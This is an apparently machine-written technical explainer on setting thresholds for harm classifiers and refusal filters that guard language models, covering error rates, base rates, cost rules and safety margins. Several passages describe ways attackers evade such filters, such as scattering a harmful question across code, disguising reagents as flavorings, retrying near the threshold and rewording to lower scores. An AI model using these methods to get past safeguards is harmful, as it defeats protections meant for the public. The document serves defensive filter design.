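# Setting decision thresholds for harm classifiers and refusal filters when score distributions are uncertain

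## What a harm classifier's score means and what a threshold does

A harm classifier is a program that gives a score to a request to an AI system or to the system's response. A higher score means that the text is more likely to be harmful. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system blocks the text, hands the request to a weaker model or sends it for review. Companies use these classifiers with large language models because a model's own training to refuse can fail. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports automated tests with 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Against an unguarded Claude model, 86% succeeded, compared with 4.4% once classifiers screened its inputs and outputs.

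A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. An operator who knew the exact score distributions for both kinds of request could calculate both effects in advance. In practice, operators have to choose a threshold using samples that are often small, out of date or drawn from the wrong population.

### What the classifier reads

A classifier that scores only the prompt can stop a request before the model answers, but in a harmful exchange either the prompt or the response can look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that exploit this. An attacker can defeat a prompt filter by scattering a harmful question across the functions of an innocent-looking program and having the model reassemble it. To defeat a filter that scores only the response, the attacker can have the model refer to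 chemical reagents as food flavorings. The paper's remedy was to score the response in the context of its prompt. People paid to attack this system found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the older pair of filters. That is about half the rate, but with so few vulnerabilities found, the difference could be due to chance.

The text being scored may also include things the user didn't write. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Fable models cover files, memory and web search results as well as the latest message.

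Long answers reach the user while the model is still writing them, so some classifiers score them along the way. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) reruns a small classifier after each completed sentence and stops the answer as soon as the estimated probability of harm reaches the threshold. A 20-sentence answer is therefore checked 20 times, and a single high score ends it. If each check wrongly flagged harmless text once in 1,000 times, independently of the others, the system would cut off about 2% of harmless 20-sentence answers. The real figure would be lower because successive checks share most of their text, but a false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per check or per answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the score over neighbouring tokens (the word fragments a model produces one at a time), so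 that one isolated high score does not end a harmless answer.

### What form the score takes

Many classifiers return a number between 0 and 1. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents one that returns 14 such numbers, one for each category of harm. Others use log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.9999 become log-odds of 0, 4.6 and 9.2. The conversion spreads out scores near 1 but keeps every item in the same order, so a threshold on one scale has an exact equivalent on the other.

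A language model that serves as a guard usually writes a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", instead of a score. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails adapted to local language use, recovers a score from the probability that the model assigned to the first token of its verdict. A model can also write a rating on a short scale, which leaves few places to put a threshold. Google's *Safety and content filters* sorts scores into four levels (negligible, low, medium, high), and customers can start blocking at any of the upper three.

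Scores that bunch together cause the same trouble on a continuous scale. Ovalle and colleagues found that, at default settings, their classifier and a general-purpose reasoning model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, performed almost equally on harmful requests, with F1 scores (a measure that combines precision with the share of harm caught) of 88.8% and 88.5%. They then set each threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests. Their classifier still caught 78.6% of the harmful ones, while DeepSeek caught 46.6%. The reasoning models' verdict probabilities cluster near 0 or 1, so a threshold high enough to meet the 5% limit also misses many violations. Ovalle and colleagues used their own benchmark and policy, which probably favored their classifier, but the explanation does not depend on that.

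A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. If a classifier is calibrated, about nine in ten of the items it scores at 0.9 are harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a comparison of guard models, found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers but that their confidence was less reliable. Qwen3Guard also misclassified a relatively large share of all test items with a confidence above 90%. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes its scores only as the model's "confidence".

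### What may follow a flag

A classifier flags an item when the score reaches the threshold, and what the system does next varies. Anthropic's Fable models send most flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology to a less capable Opus model and notify the user, but they block attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The company at first rerouted some requests about AI development without telling users, and Fortune (2026) reported that a backlash led it to promise more openness.

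*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open classifier whose confident findings of cyber abuse lead to an automatic block, while less confident findings of regulated advice go to a larger classifier or a human reviewer. A flag can also affect later requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that can refuse a broader range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

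The consequence of a flag determines how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, the first classifier, which uses little compute, flagged about 5.5% of traffic, because its flags only triggered a closer check by a second classifier. The complete system refused 0.05% of traffic. When a team reviews logged conversations, as Ovalle and colleagues intend, a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time, but the user never notices it.

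### Error rates, precision and the ROC curve

Two rates describe a classifier's errors at a given threshold. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful items that score below the threshold. The false positive rate is the share of benign items that score at or above it. Neither depends on the base rate, which is the share of all traffic that is harmful. The base rate is needed to calculate precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful.

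In a hypothetical example, benign requests' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and harmful requests' scores follow N(4,1). A threshold t has a false positive rate of 1 − Φ(t) and a miss rate of Φ(t − 4), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. One request in 10,000 is harmful, so a million requests include 100 harmful and 999,900 benign ones.

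| Threshold | False positive rate | Miss rate | Benign requests flagged | Harmful requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.14% | about 158,600 | 99.9 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | about 22,700 | 97.7 | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 15.9% | about 1,350 | 84.1 | 5.9% |

At threshold 2 the classifier is right about 97.7% of harmful requests and 97.7% of benign ones. It nevertheless flags roughly 22,700 benign requests alongside 98 harmful ones, or some 230 false alarms for each true one, because benign requests are so much more numerous. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that monitor language models, uses the general formula. With base rate π, miss rate m and false positive rate f,

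precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f].

If 1% of requests were harmful, the same threshold of 2 would have a precision of 30%, but on a test set that was half harmful, its precision would be 97.7%. An operator can therefore learn almost nothing about live traffic from a precision measured on such a test set. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends stating the assumed base rate and giving precision over a plausible range of base rates. The formula also limits the precision a real system can reach. Cunningham and colleagues' filter refuses 0.05% of traffic, or 500 requests in a million. If the base rate were 1 in 10,000, at most 100 of those 500 could be harmful, so precision could not exceed 20% even if the filter caught every harmful request.

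The three rows of the table are points on the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the share of harmful items caught (one minus the miss rate) against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the error rates along this curve, and only a better classifier, or better information for it, raises the curve. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), on hazard detection at construction sites, therefore counts an intervention as an improvement only if its result lies above the curve that threshold changes alone would trace.

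A common summary is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the example it is 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, whether precision is 0.06% or 5.9%, because it doesn't depend on the threshold or the base rate.

The example also shows why a default threshold may not suit real traffic. At score s, the harmful distribution is e^(4s−8) times as high as the benign one. The two are equal at a score of 2, so a well-calibrated classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign requests would give a request with that score a probability of 0.5. In traffic where one request in 10,000 is harmful, the true probability at that score is still one in 10,000, the same as before scoring. At a score of 4, the centre of the harmful distribution, the classifier would return 0.9997, while the true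 probability in traffic is about 23%. Ovalle and colleagues set a default threshold of 0.5 but advise users to treat it as a starting point and choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

### The harm boundary and the threshold

The example has so far assumed that every request is either harmful or benign, but someone has to decide where to draw that line. The harm boundary is the point on a scale of actual harmfulness beyond which a request should be blocked. Setting it means judging how much an answer would help someone do damage and how much of that help is tolerable. For Anthropic's first classifiers, the boundary came from a written list of principles that allowed, for instance, recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The threshold, by contrast, is a number on a particular classifier's scale and has no meaning apart from that classifier.

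The score and the boundary differ most visibly when the score measures likelihood and the boundary concerns severity. Google's *Safety settings* page compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first may be more likely to count as unsafe, while a reader might consider the second more severe. The Gemini API blocks on probability alone. Google's cloud service also computes a severity score, and its documentation notes that content can score low on one and high on the other. Raising a probability threshold does not restrict a filter to more severe harms.

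People also disagree about where the boundary lies. When annotators for *PreAct-Bench* rated cases from 0 to 5, their agreement averaged 0.469, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, had language models judge the same records of AI agents' behaviour under a strict and a lenient version of one policy. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all in the expected direction. Rewordings of the policy that human annotators had certified as equivalent also changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes expected from repetition alone. Changing the policy relabels items, which changes the harmful and benign score distributions and both error rates, even if every score and the threshold stay the same.

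Operators may deliberately block requests that fall short of the boundary, in a band called a safety margin. Anthropic calls its Fable safeguards "intentionally broad". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that shortly after launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. An outsider cannot tell from one such case whether the company chose a wide margin or the classifier scored the question badly.

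### Three kinds of uncertainty

Even with the boundary fixed, an operator can be unsure of a threshold's effects for reasons that call for different remedies.

One source of uncertainty is noise in a single request's score. The same text may score differently on a second run. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of language models as judges, had one fixed judge compare 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with its deliberate randomness turned off. The judge gave the same verdict every time for 40 pairs and varied on the other 10. The task was choosing the better answer, so these figures may not carry over to harm, but noise should still matter for items close to the threshold and hardly at all for the rest. If the operator scores each calibration example once, as in live use, the measured distributions already include this noise and the average error rates come out right. The operator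 still can't predict which borderline requests will get through, which gives an attacker a reason to try again. Averaging several scores of the same text reduces the noise.

Another is limited knowledge of the score distributions. Operators set thresholds from a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training, and this set may be too small. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) recalibrated several guards on 71 benign robot instructions so that each flagged one of them, which meant that the one or two highest-scoring instructions determined each threshold. A large set can still come from the wrong population. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of 10,000 prompts from one public collection of chats, and the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from another. More prompts from the first collection would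 not have revealed this difference.

Harmful examples are scarcer still. In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 requests contains one harmful request on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. This rarity also makes the base rate hard to measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains that when violations are rare, the labeller's false positives greatly inflate the count. A labeller that caught every harmful request but wrongly marked 1% of benign ones would put the example's base rate at 1.01%, about a hundred times too high.

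The distributions can also change after the operator has measured them. Suppose an update to the model added exactly 1 to every score in the example. The threshold of 2 would then act like the old threshold of 1, flagging 15.9% of benign requests instead of 2.3%, but the ROC curve would not change. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured a similar effect. They kept a classifier and its threshold fixed while replacing the language model whose internal states it reads. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The area under the ROC curve moved by at most 0.0058 in all the main comparisons where the false positive rate at least doubled or halved, so a check on that area alone would have missed the failure. OpenAI keeps upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns users that policies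 built on the scores may need recalibration.

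## Choosing a threshold from costs, base rates and error limits

Even an operator who knew both score distributions exactly would have to decide how many harmless requests to block in order to stop one more harmful one. One way to decide is to put a cost on each kind of error. Let c_FP be the cost of blocking a benign request, c_FN the cost of letting a harmful one through, and p the probability that a request with a given score is harmful. Blocking the request has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, and allowing it has an expected cost of p·c_FN. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

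p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for classifiers in general. The rule can justify acting on a small probability, such as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false block, the operator should block any request with at least a 1 in 10,001 chance of being harmful.

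The operator has to measure all costs from the same baseline, whether or not they are sums of money. Elkan criticises a well-known loan dataset for failing to do this. In its cost table, rejecting a good customer costs 1 and rejecting a bad one costs 0, although the bank has the same cash after either rejection. For a filter, the cost of a false block is what the user loses compared with getting the normal answer, which may be little if a slightly weaker model replies instead. The cost of a miss is the harm that a block would have prevented, which is smaller if the attacker can easily find the same information elsewhere.

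### From a probability to a score

To turn the rule into a threshold on the score, it helps to work with odds. The odds that a request is harmful start at π/(1 − π), where π is the base rate. In the running example, a score of s multiplies them by e^(4s−8), the ratio of the harmful density to the benign one. The operator should therefore block when

[π/(1 − π)] · e^(4s−8) ≥ c_FP/c_FN.

Taking logarithms and solving for s gives the best threshold:

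t* = 2 + (1/4)·ln[(1 − π)c_FP / (π c_FN)].

With one harmful request in 10,000, a million requests give these results:

| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Block if the probability of harm is at least | t* | Benign requests blocked | Harmful requests missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4.30 | about 8 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.58 | about 5,000 | 7.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 2.00 | about 22,700 | 2.3 |
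| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1.42 | about 77,200 | 0.5 |

The first row corresponds to the default probability threshold of 0.5 in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. When applied to true probabilities, this default treats a miss and a false block as equally bad, and here it would miss 62% of harmful requests. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, the same default corresponds to a score of 2, which is the best threshold when a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a false block.

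The rule also assumes that the probabilities are accurate. Elkan discusses naive Bayes classifiers, which tend to rank items correctly but usually give probabilities that are too extreme. The remedy is to find by experiment which output corresponds to the desired probability. Overconfident guard models need the same adjustment.

### How much a wrong input matters

The formula uses the base rate and the two costs only through a single ratio, so an error of a factor of two in any of them moves t* by 0.17, and a factor of ten moves it by 0.58. Suppose an operator who considers one miss as bad as 10,000 false blocks relies on the labeller from the previous section, which estimated the base rate at 1.01% instead of 0.01%. The calculated threshold falls from 2.00 to 0.84, and the filter blocks 20% of benign requests instead of 2.3%.

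Smaller errors do little damage. At the correct threshold of 2.00, the expected cost of both errors together is equivalent to about 45,500 false blocks per million requests. Misestimating the cost of a miss by a factor of two, in either direction, raises this total by about 7%, while a factor of ten raises it by about 80%. A rough estimate of the costs is therefore good enough if it has the right order of magnitude. The threshold is more sensitive to these errors when the classifier is weaker. If harmful scores were centred on 2 instead of 4, a tenfold error would move t* by 1.15.

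Developers sometimes put weights on error rates rather than on individual errors. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 on false positives in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. Because attacks are a very small share of traffic, one miss changes the miss rate far more than one false positive changes the false positive rate. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, those weights would treat one miss as being as bad as about 1,000 false positives, even though the weight on the false positive rate is ten times larger.

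The team had first given misses a weight of 1, which under the same assumption treats one miss as being as bad as only 200 false blocks. With that weight, the probe they later selected missed 17% of short attack prompts and 70% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. With a weight of 5, those miss rates fell to 9% and 42%, while false positives on ordinary coding prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%. The weights also determined which of 100 training runs the team kept, so the threshold may not account for the whole difference. Kramár and colleagues changed the weight because the original miss rates were extremely high, so in effect they chose it by looking at the error rates it produced.

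### Capping one error rate

An older approach caps the rate of one error and then makes the other as rare as possible, so it needs neither costs nor a base rate. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed it for hypothesis tests in 1928 and 1933. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) applies their lemma to classifiers. Under the lemma, the best rule for a given cap flags an item when the ratio of the harmful density to the benign density exceeds a constant. In the running example that ratio rises steadily with the score, so the best rule is again a threshold. If the operator allows a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09. The filter then blocks about 1,000 benign requests in a million and misses 18 of the 100 harmful ones.

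Developers often cap false positives because they can measure them without labeling any requests. Nearly all ordinary traffic is benign, so the share of all requests that a filter flags is close to its false positive rate. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, the two differ by at most 0.01 percentage points. Refusals also annoy paying users. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a refusal rate of 0.38% had made Anthropic's earlier classifiers harder to deploy.

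Their own team set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This also made the classifiers easier to compare, since at equal refusal rates the better one stops more attacks. The systems with these thresholds refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of live traffic. The thresholds were therefore stricter on false positives than a 0.1% cap on live traffic would have required, so the systems presumably missed more attacks than they would have under that cap.

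An operator can instead cap misses, which puts catching harmful requests ahead of sparing benign ones. To miss at most 1% of harmful requests in the example, the operator would need a threshold of 1.67 and would block about 47,000 benign requests in a million. A cap of 0.1% would mean blocking about 181,000. The operator would also need harmful examples that resemble future attacks, but attackers can change their methods in response to the filter. Cunningham and colleagues used something close to a miss cap in the first stage of a two-stage system. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of their recorded attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage for a closer check.

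The choice of which error rate to cap also determines who bears the loss if a classifier gets worse. Suppose new attacks lower the average harmful score from 4 to 3. Under the 0.1% cap on false positives, the threshold stays where it is and the miss rate rises from 18% to 54%, which users would not notice. An operator who instead kept misses at 1% would have to block 25% of benign requests, and users would soon complain.

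Neither cap controls everything an operator cares about. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that the usual 5% cap in hypothesis testing is a convention, and that the uncapped error becomes very likely near the boundary between the two hypotheses. If one kind of harmful request had the same score distribution as benign requests, a filter with a 0.1% cap on false positives would let it through 99.9% of the time. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that a threshold that meets the cap on a calibration set may exceed it in use. A guarantee therefore has to allow for sample size.

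*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) limits both types of error by letting the classifier leave some cases undecided. In the example, an operator could allow requests that score below 1, block those that score at least 3 and send the rest to a reviewer. The filter would misclassify 0.16% of the benign requests it decided and 0.16% of the harmful ones. The reviewer would have to decide about 157,000 of every million requests.

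### The Youden index and the pessimistic threshold

Researchers who have a labelled test set but no costs for the two kinds of error often choose the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is one minus the sum of the miss rate and the false positive rate. In the running example, that threshold is 2.00, where the two densities are equal.

The index gives the two rates equal weight, which implies that one miss is as bad as (1 − π)/π false blocks, or about 10,000 at the example's base rate. If harmful requests were one in a million, the Youden threshold would stay at 2.00, but one miss would count as much as about a million false blocks. An operator has no obvious reason to care more about each harmful request when such requests are rarer.

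A more cautious option is to place the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, call this the pessimistic threshold and compare it with the Youden threshold. They trained three classifiers of toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and set both thresholds on 100 harmful and 100 benign items. Their published precision and recall figures imply these counts:

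| Classifier | Youden threshold | Harmful items missed | Benign items flagged | Pessimistic threshold | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 14 | 6 | 0.13 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 15 | 25 | 0.15 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0 | 3 | 0.80 | 3 |

The pessimistic threshold is set to miss none of the 100 harmful items, which for two of the three classifiers means flagging most of the benign ones.

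Kezins and colleagues then fitted bell-shaped distributions to each classifier's internal representations of 10,000 harmful items and calculated how much of each fitted distribution would score above each threshold. Between the Youden threshold and the pessimistic one, the share rose from 55% to 100% for BERT and from 90% to 98% for GPT-2, and stayed at 80% for Llama. These percentages describe the fitted distributions, so even BERT's 100% did not mean that it caught every known harmful item. The lowest scores among the 10,000 items were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all below the pessimistic thresholds.

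This outcome was predictable. If 101 harmful items come from the same population in random order, the last has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring lower than all the others, so about 1% of further items should fall below a minimum set by 100. Collecting more examples also tends to lower the threshold and raise the false positive rate. In the running example, the lowest of 100 harmful scores would be about 1.5 on average, with a false positive rate of 7%. The lowest of 10,000 would be about 0.15, with a false positive rate of 44%. Because one item sets the threshold, a single benign text mislabeled as harmful could make it much too low. The minimum is more useful for finding low-scoring examples to inspect than for setting a deployment threshold.

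### A limit on lost quality: Redwood Research, 2022

An operator can also limit the damage from false positives rather than their number. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth, and a classifier estimated the probability that the new sentence described a character being injured. If the estimate was too high, the system drew new sentences until one passed.

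The researchers wanted the lowest threshold that kept the stories about as good as before. They asked contractors to compare pairs of sentences and estimated how often a reader would prefer the filtered system's sentence to an unfiltered one, where 50% meant no loss of quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48%. The thresholds for the four classifiers they tested were about 0.2%, so the system rejected sentences with even a slight estimated chance of describing an injury.

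The filter reduced the share of sentences that described an injury from 2.4% to an estimated 0.002% to 0.005%. These estimates are imprecise because each classifier missed only two or three of the 2,447 test sentences that described an injury. The false positive rates were between 24% and 28%, which would be too high for a filter that refuses users' questions. Here a false positive did almost no harm because the system could write another harmless sentence. Ziegler and colleagues cautioned that other tasks might not allow such strict thresholds.

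The low threshold offered much less protection against people trying to beat it. Training on adversarial examples doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure but did not measurably change failures on ordinary stories. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the team's rewriting tools and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of injury, below every threshold the team had chosen. Redwood acknowledged that its first public account had been too positive and moved on to simpler tasks. Its classifiers were tiny by current standards, so their mistakes are mainly of historical interest.

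### Costs and base rates known only as ranges

An operator may know only that a miss costs as much as 1,000 to 100,000 false blocks. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Cost Sensitive Classification* (2018) distinguishes two general approaches to such uncertainty. The Bayesian approach assigns probabilities to the possible values and minimises the average cost. The minimax approach minimises the worst-case cost, which suits an operator who has no idea which values are likely. Either approach can instead minimise regret, which is the extra cost compared with the best choice for the true values.

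These approaches give different thresholds in the running example:

| What the operator minimises | Threshold | Benign requests blocked per million | Harmful requests missed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case cost | 1.42 | about 77,200 | 0.5 |
| Average cost, if 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 are equally likely | 1.67 | about 47,200 | 1.0 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.73 | about 41,900 | 1.2 |
| Worst-case ratio of actual to best possible cost | 2.00 | about 22,700 | 2.3 |

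The worst-case rule assumes the highest price for a miss, so a single extreme estimate can decide the threshold. The average is also vulnerable to extreme estimates, since most of the mean of 37,000 comes from the largest of the three prices. Minimising worst-case regret takes some account of the possibility that the price of a miss is low and that false blocks were unnecessary. It seems the most sensible of the four rules for an operator who has a defensible range but no view about which values within it are more likely.

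The worst case is less obvious if both costs vary. Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, show that an operator can discard any pair of costs if another pair is at least as high in both costs. If only one pair remains, it determines the threshold. Otherwise, the threshold to use is either the best one for a single remaining pair or one at which two remaining pairs give equal total costs.

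Suppose a false block costs 1 and a miss costs 100,000 in one setting, and they cost 10 and 10,000 in another. The best thresholds are 1.42 and 2.58 respectively, but the minimax threshold is 2.00, where the total cost is the same in both settings. Wang and Tang also warn against rescaling each pair of costs so that a false block always costs 1. Rescaling doesn't change the best threshold for each pair, but it makes the total costs impossible to compare between settings.

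When the base rate is unknown, the classical minimax solution sets the threshold so that the expected cost is the same at every base rate. *Design of Data-Driven Mathematical Laws for Optimal Statistical Classification Systems* (2016) calls this an equalizer rule. If a miss counts as much as 10,000 false blocks, the example's threshold would be about 0.09, and the filter would block 46% of benign requests. The threshold is this low because it is set for the worst-case base rate, which here is about 17% of all traffic. If the operator is confident that the rate lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, the minimax threshold for that range is a more reasonable 1.42.

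A cost curve can show whether the uncertainty matters at all. The horizontal axis combines the base rate and the costs into one number between 0 and 1,

x = π c_FN / [π c_FN + (1 − π)c_FP],

and the vertical axis gives the expected cost on a standard scale, (1 − x)f + xm, where f is the false positive rate and m the miss rate. Each threshold appears as a straight line running from f on the left to m on the right, and the lowest line at any x marks the best of the candidates. At the example's base rate, the lines for thresholds 2.00 and 2.58 cross where a miss costs about 3,300 false blocks. Someone choosing between those two thresholds needs to know only whether the true price is above or below that figure.

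### Whether a catastrophe can have a price

Many people would object to weighing costs this way when the harm is a mass killing. Nobody can say how many unanswered chemistry questions equal one successful attack, and any figure would look arbitrary or callous. A cap on false positives seems to avoid the problem.

It avoids stating a price, but any threshold implies one. Rearranging the formula for t* shows that an operator in the running example who chooses a threshold of t acts as if a miss cost

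c_FN/c_FP = [(1 − π)/π] · e^(8−4t)

false blocks. A threshold of 1 implies a price of about 546,000, a threshold of 3 implies about 183, and the 0.1% cap on false positives implies about 128. Only an operator who blocked every request could claim to treat the harm as infinitely costly. Ziegler and colleagues noted that they could have given catastrophes a very large negative value within their measure of quality. They kept the two apart for a practical reason, so that ordinary training could improve quality while other methods concentrated on rare failures. Their threshold still traded one against the other.

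Setting the same cap on false blocks for every service can let through more harmful requests without sparing benign ones. Two services might each receive a million requests and have the example's score distributions, but with one harmful request in 10,000 on the first and one in 1,000 on the second. If each may block at most 0.1% of benign requests, the operator blocks about 2,000 benign requests in total and misses about 200 of the 1,100 harmful ones. At that threshold, catching one more harmful request would mean blocking about 128 more benign requests on the first service but only about 13 on the second. Raising the first threshold to 3.49 and lowering the second to 2.92 makes these two numbers equal. The operator then misses only about 170 harmful requests while still blocking about 2,000 benign ones.

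The objection is right that the number of false blocks treated as equivalent to one miss is uncertain. If the operator knows the base rate only to within a factor of ten either way, the 0.1% cap could imply any number from 13 to about 1,300. That number is also an average over misses that may differ enormously in severity. It can still show that a threshold is bad. Someone who thinks that even 1,300 is far too low for help with a biological weapon has reason to lower the threshold or find a better classifier, even without agreement on the right number.

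## Safety margins: blocking below the harm boundary

An operator can also set a low threshold by estimating how far below the harm boundary a harmful request might score. No classifier measures harm exactly, so if the threshold sits at the boundary, about half of the requests that are only just harmful will score too low and pass. Lowering the threshold by a safety margin catches most of them.

### A noisy measurement of harm

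Suppose that a request has a true harm h, and that its score is h plus an error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The operator wants to block everything at or above the harm boundary H and sets the threshold at

t = H − kσ,

where k is the width of the margin in standard deviations of the error. A request exactly at the boundary passes only if its error is below −kσ, which has a probability of Φ(−k). That is 50% with no margin, 5% for k = 1.645, 1% for k = 2.33 and 0.1% for k = 3.09. More harmful requests pass less often. With k = 1.645, a request that lies a further σ above the boundary has only a 0.4% chance of passing. In this model Φ(−k) is therefore the miss rate for the hardest cases, and the average over all harmful requests is lower.

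The formula works only if scores and harm are on the same scale. An operator could put them on one by asking experts to rate the harm of a sample of requests and fitting the classifier's scores to those ratings. The error then includes any gap between a fitted score and the experts' rating, such as one caused by odd wording or by a language the classifier handles badly. Averaging repeated scores reduces only the part of the error that changes from run to run.

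A wrong value for σ can make the margin much too small. If the errors are twice as large as the operator believes, a margin meant to miss 0.1% of boundary requests misses 6% of them, and one meant to miss 1% misses 12%. These percentages also assume a normal distribution, and very low scores may be more common than a normal distribution predicts.

### Guard bands

Testing laboratories use a similar safety margin, called a guard band. Suppose a regulation allows at most 10 micrograms of a metal per litre of water, and a laboratory's measurements have a standard uncertainty of 0.5 micrograms per litre. A reading of 9.9 is weak evidence that the water complies, so the laboratory might pass only samples that read 9 or less. JCGM 106 (2012), an international guide to measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment, defines the guard band as the interval between the legal limit and the laboratory's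 stricter one. ILAC-G8 (2019), a guideline for accredited laboratories, describes a guard band of two standard uncertainties, as in this example, as a common choice and gives the chance of wrongly passing a sample as less than 2.5%.

JCGM 106 distinguishes specific risk, the probability that an item with a given reading breaks the limit, from global risk, the probability that an item chosen at random breaks the limit and passes anyway. Both depend on how common bad items are, which the simple multipliers in ILAC-G8 don't take into account.

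In the running example, these figures differ greatly. Suppose every harmful request lies at the boundary of 4, every benign request lies at 0, and σ is 1. A margin of k = 2.33 puts the threshold at 1.67, where a harmful request has a 1 in 100 chance of passing. A request that scores exactly 1.67 has about a 1 in 37,000 chance of being harmful. The chance that a random request is harmful and also passes is 1 in a million. A claim that a filter keeps "the risk" below 1% could refer to any of these three probabilities.

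The cost rule uses the specific risk, so an operator who picks k = 2.33 from a table of percentages implicitly treats one miss as being as bad as about 37,000 false blocks.

### What a margin costs

The margin adds to the false positives every benign request that scores between the threshold and the boundary. Its price is the amount of benign traffic inside that band. On the same assumptions as before, a million requests in the running example give these results:

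| k | Threshold | Miss rate at the boundary | Benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 50% | about 32 |
| 1.645 | 2.36 | 5% | about 9,300 |
| 2.33 | 1.67 | 1% | about 47,000 |
| 3.09 | 0.91 | 0.1% | about 181,000 |

The number of false blocks per additional harmful request caught rises steeply as the band widens, because each widening reaches further into the bulk of ordinary traffic. The ratio is about 9,500 to one when the miss rate falls from 5% to 1%, and about 149,000 to one when it falls from 1% to 0.1%.

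The same margin can block few benign requests on one service and most of them on another. Suppose a second service has the same classifier and threshold, but its users are security staff whose benign requests have an average score of 2 instead of 0. With k = 2.33, the band contains 4.7% of benign requests on the first service and 60% on the second. The margin mostly hurts people whose ordinary work lies close to the boundary, because the filter blocks 99% of the benign requests that fall just short of it.

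### Attacks that lower the score

People who want harmful answers look for wordings that score lower. If the threshold sits k standard deviations (σ) below the harm boundary and an attack lowers the score by a, a request at the boundary passes with probability Φ(a/σ − k). With k = 3.09, an attack that lowers the score by one standard deviation raises that probability from 0.1% to 1.8%, and one that lowers it by two raises it to 14%. Without a margin, the weaker attack would succeed 84% of the time.

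As long as a is smaller than the margin, attacked requests still score above the threshold on average, so most of them fail. An attack as large as the margin succeeds half the time for requests at the boundary and less often for requests well beyond it. The attacker may also retry, which raises the chance that at least one attempt succeeds.

An operator who wants to keep the same miss rate against a known attack has to widen the margin by the amount the attack lowers scores, and accept the extra false blocks.

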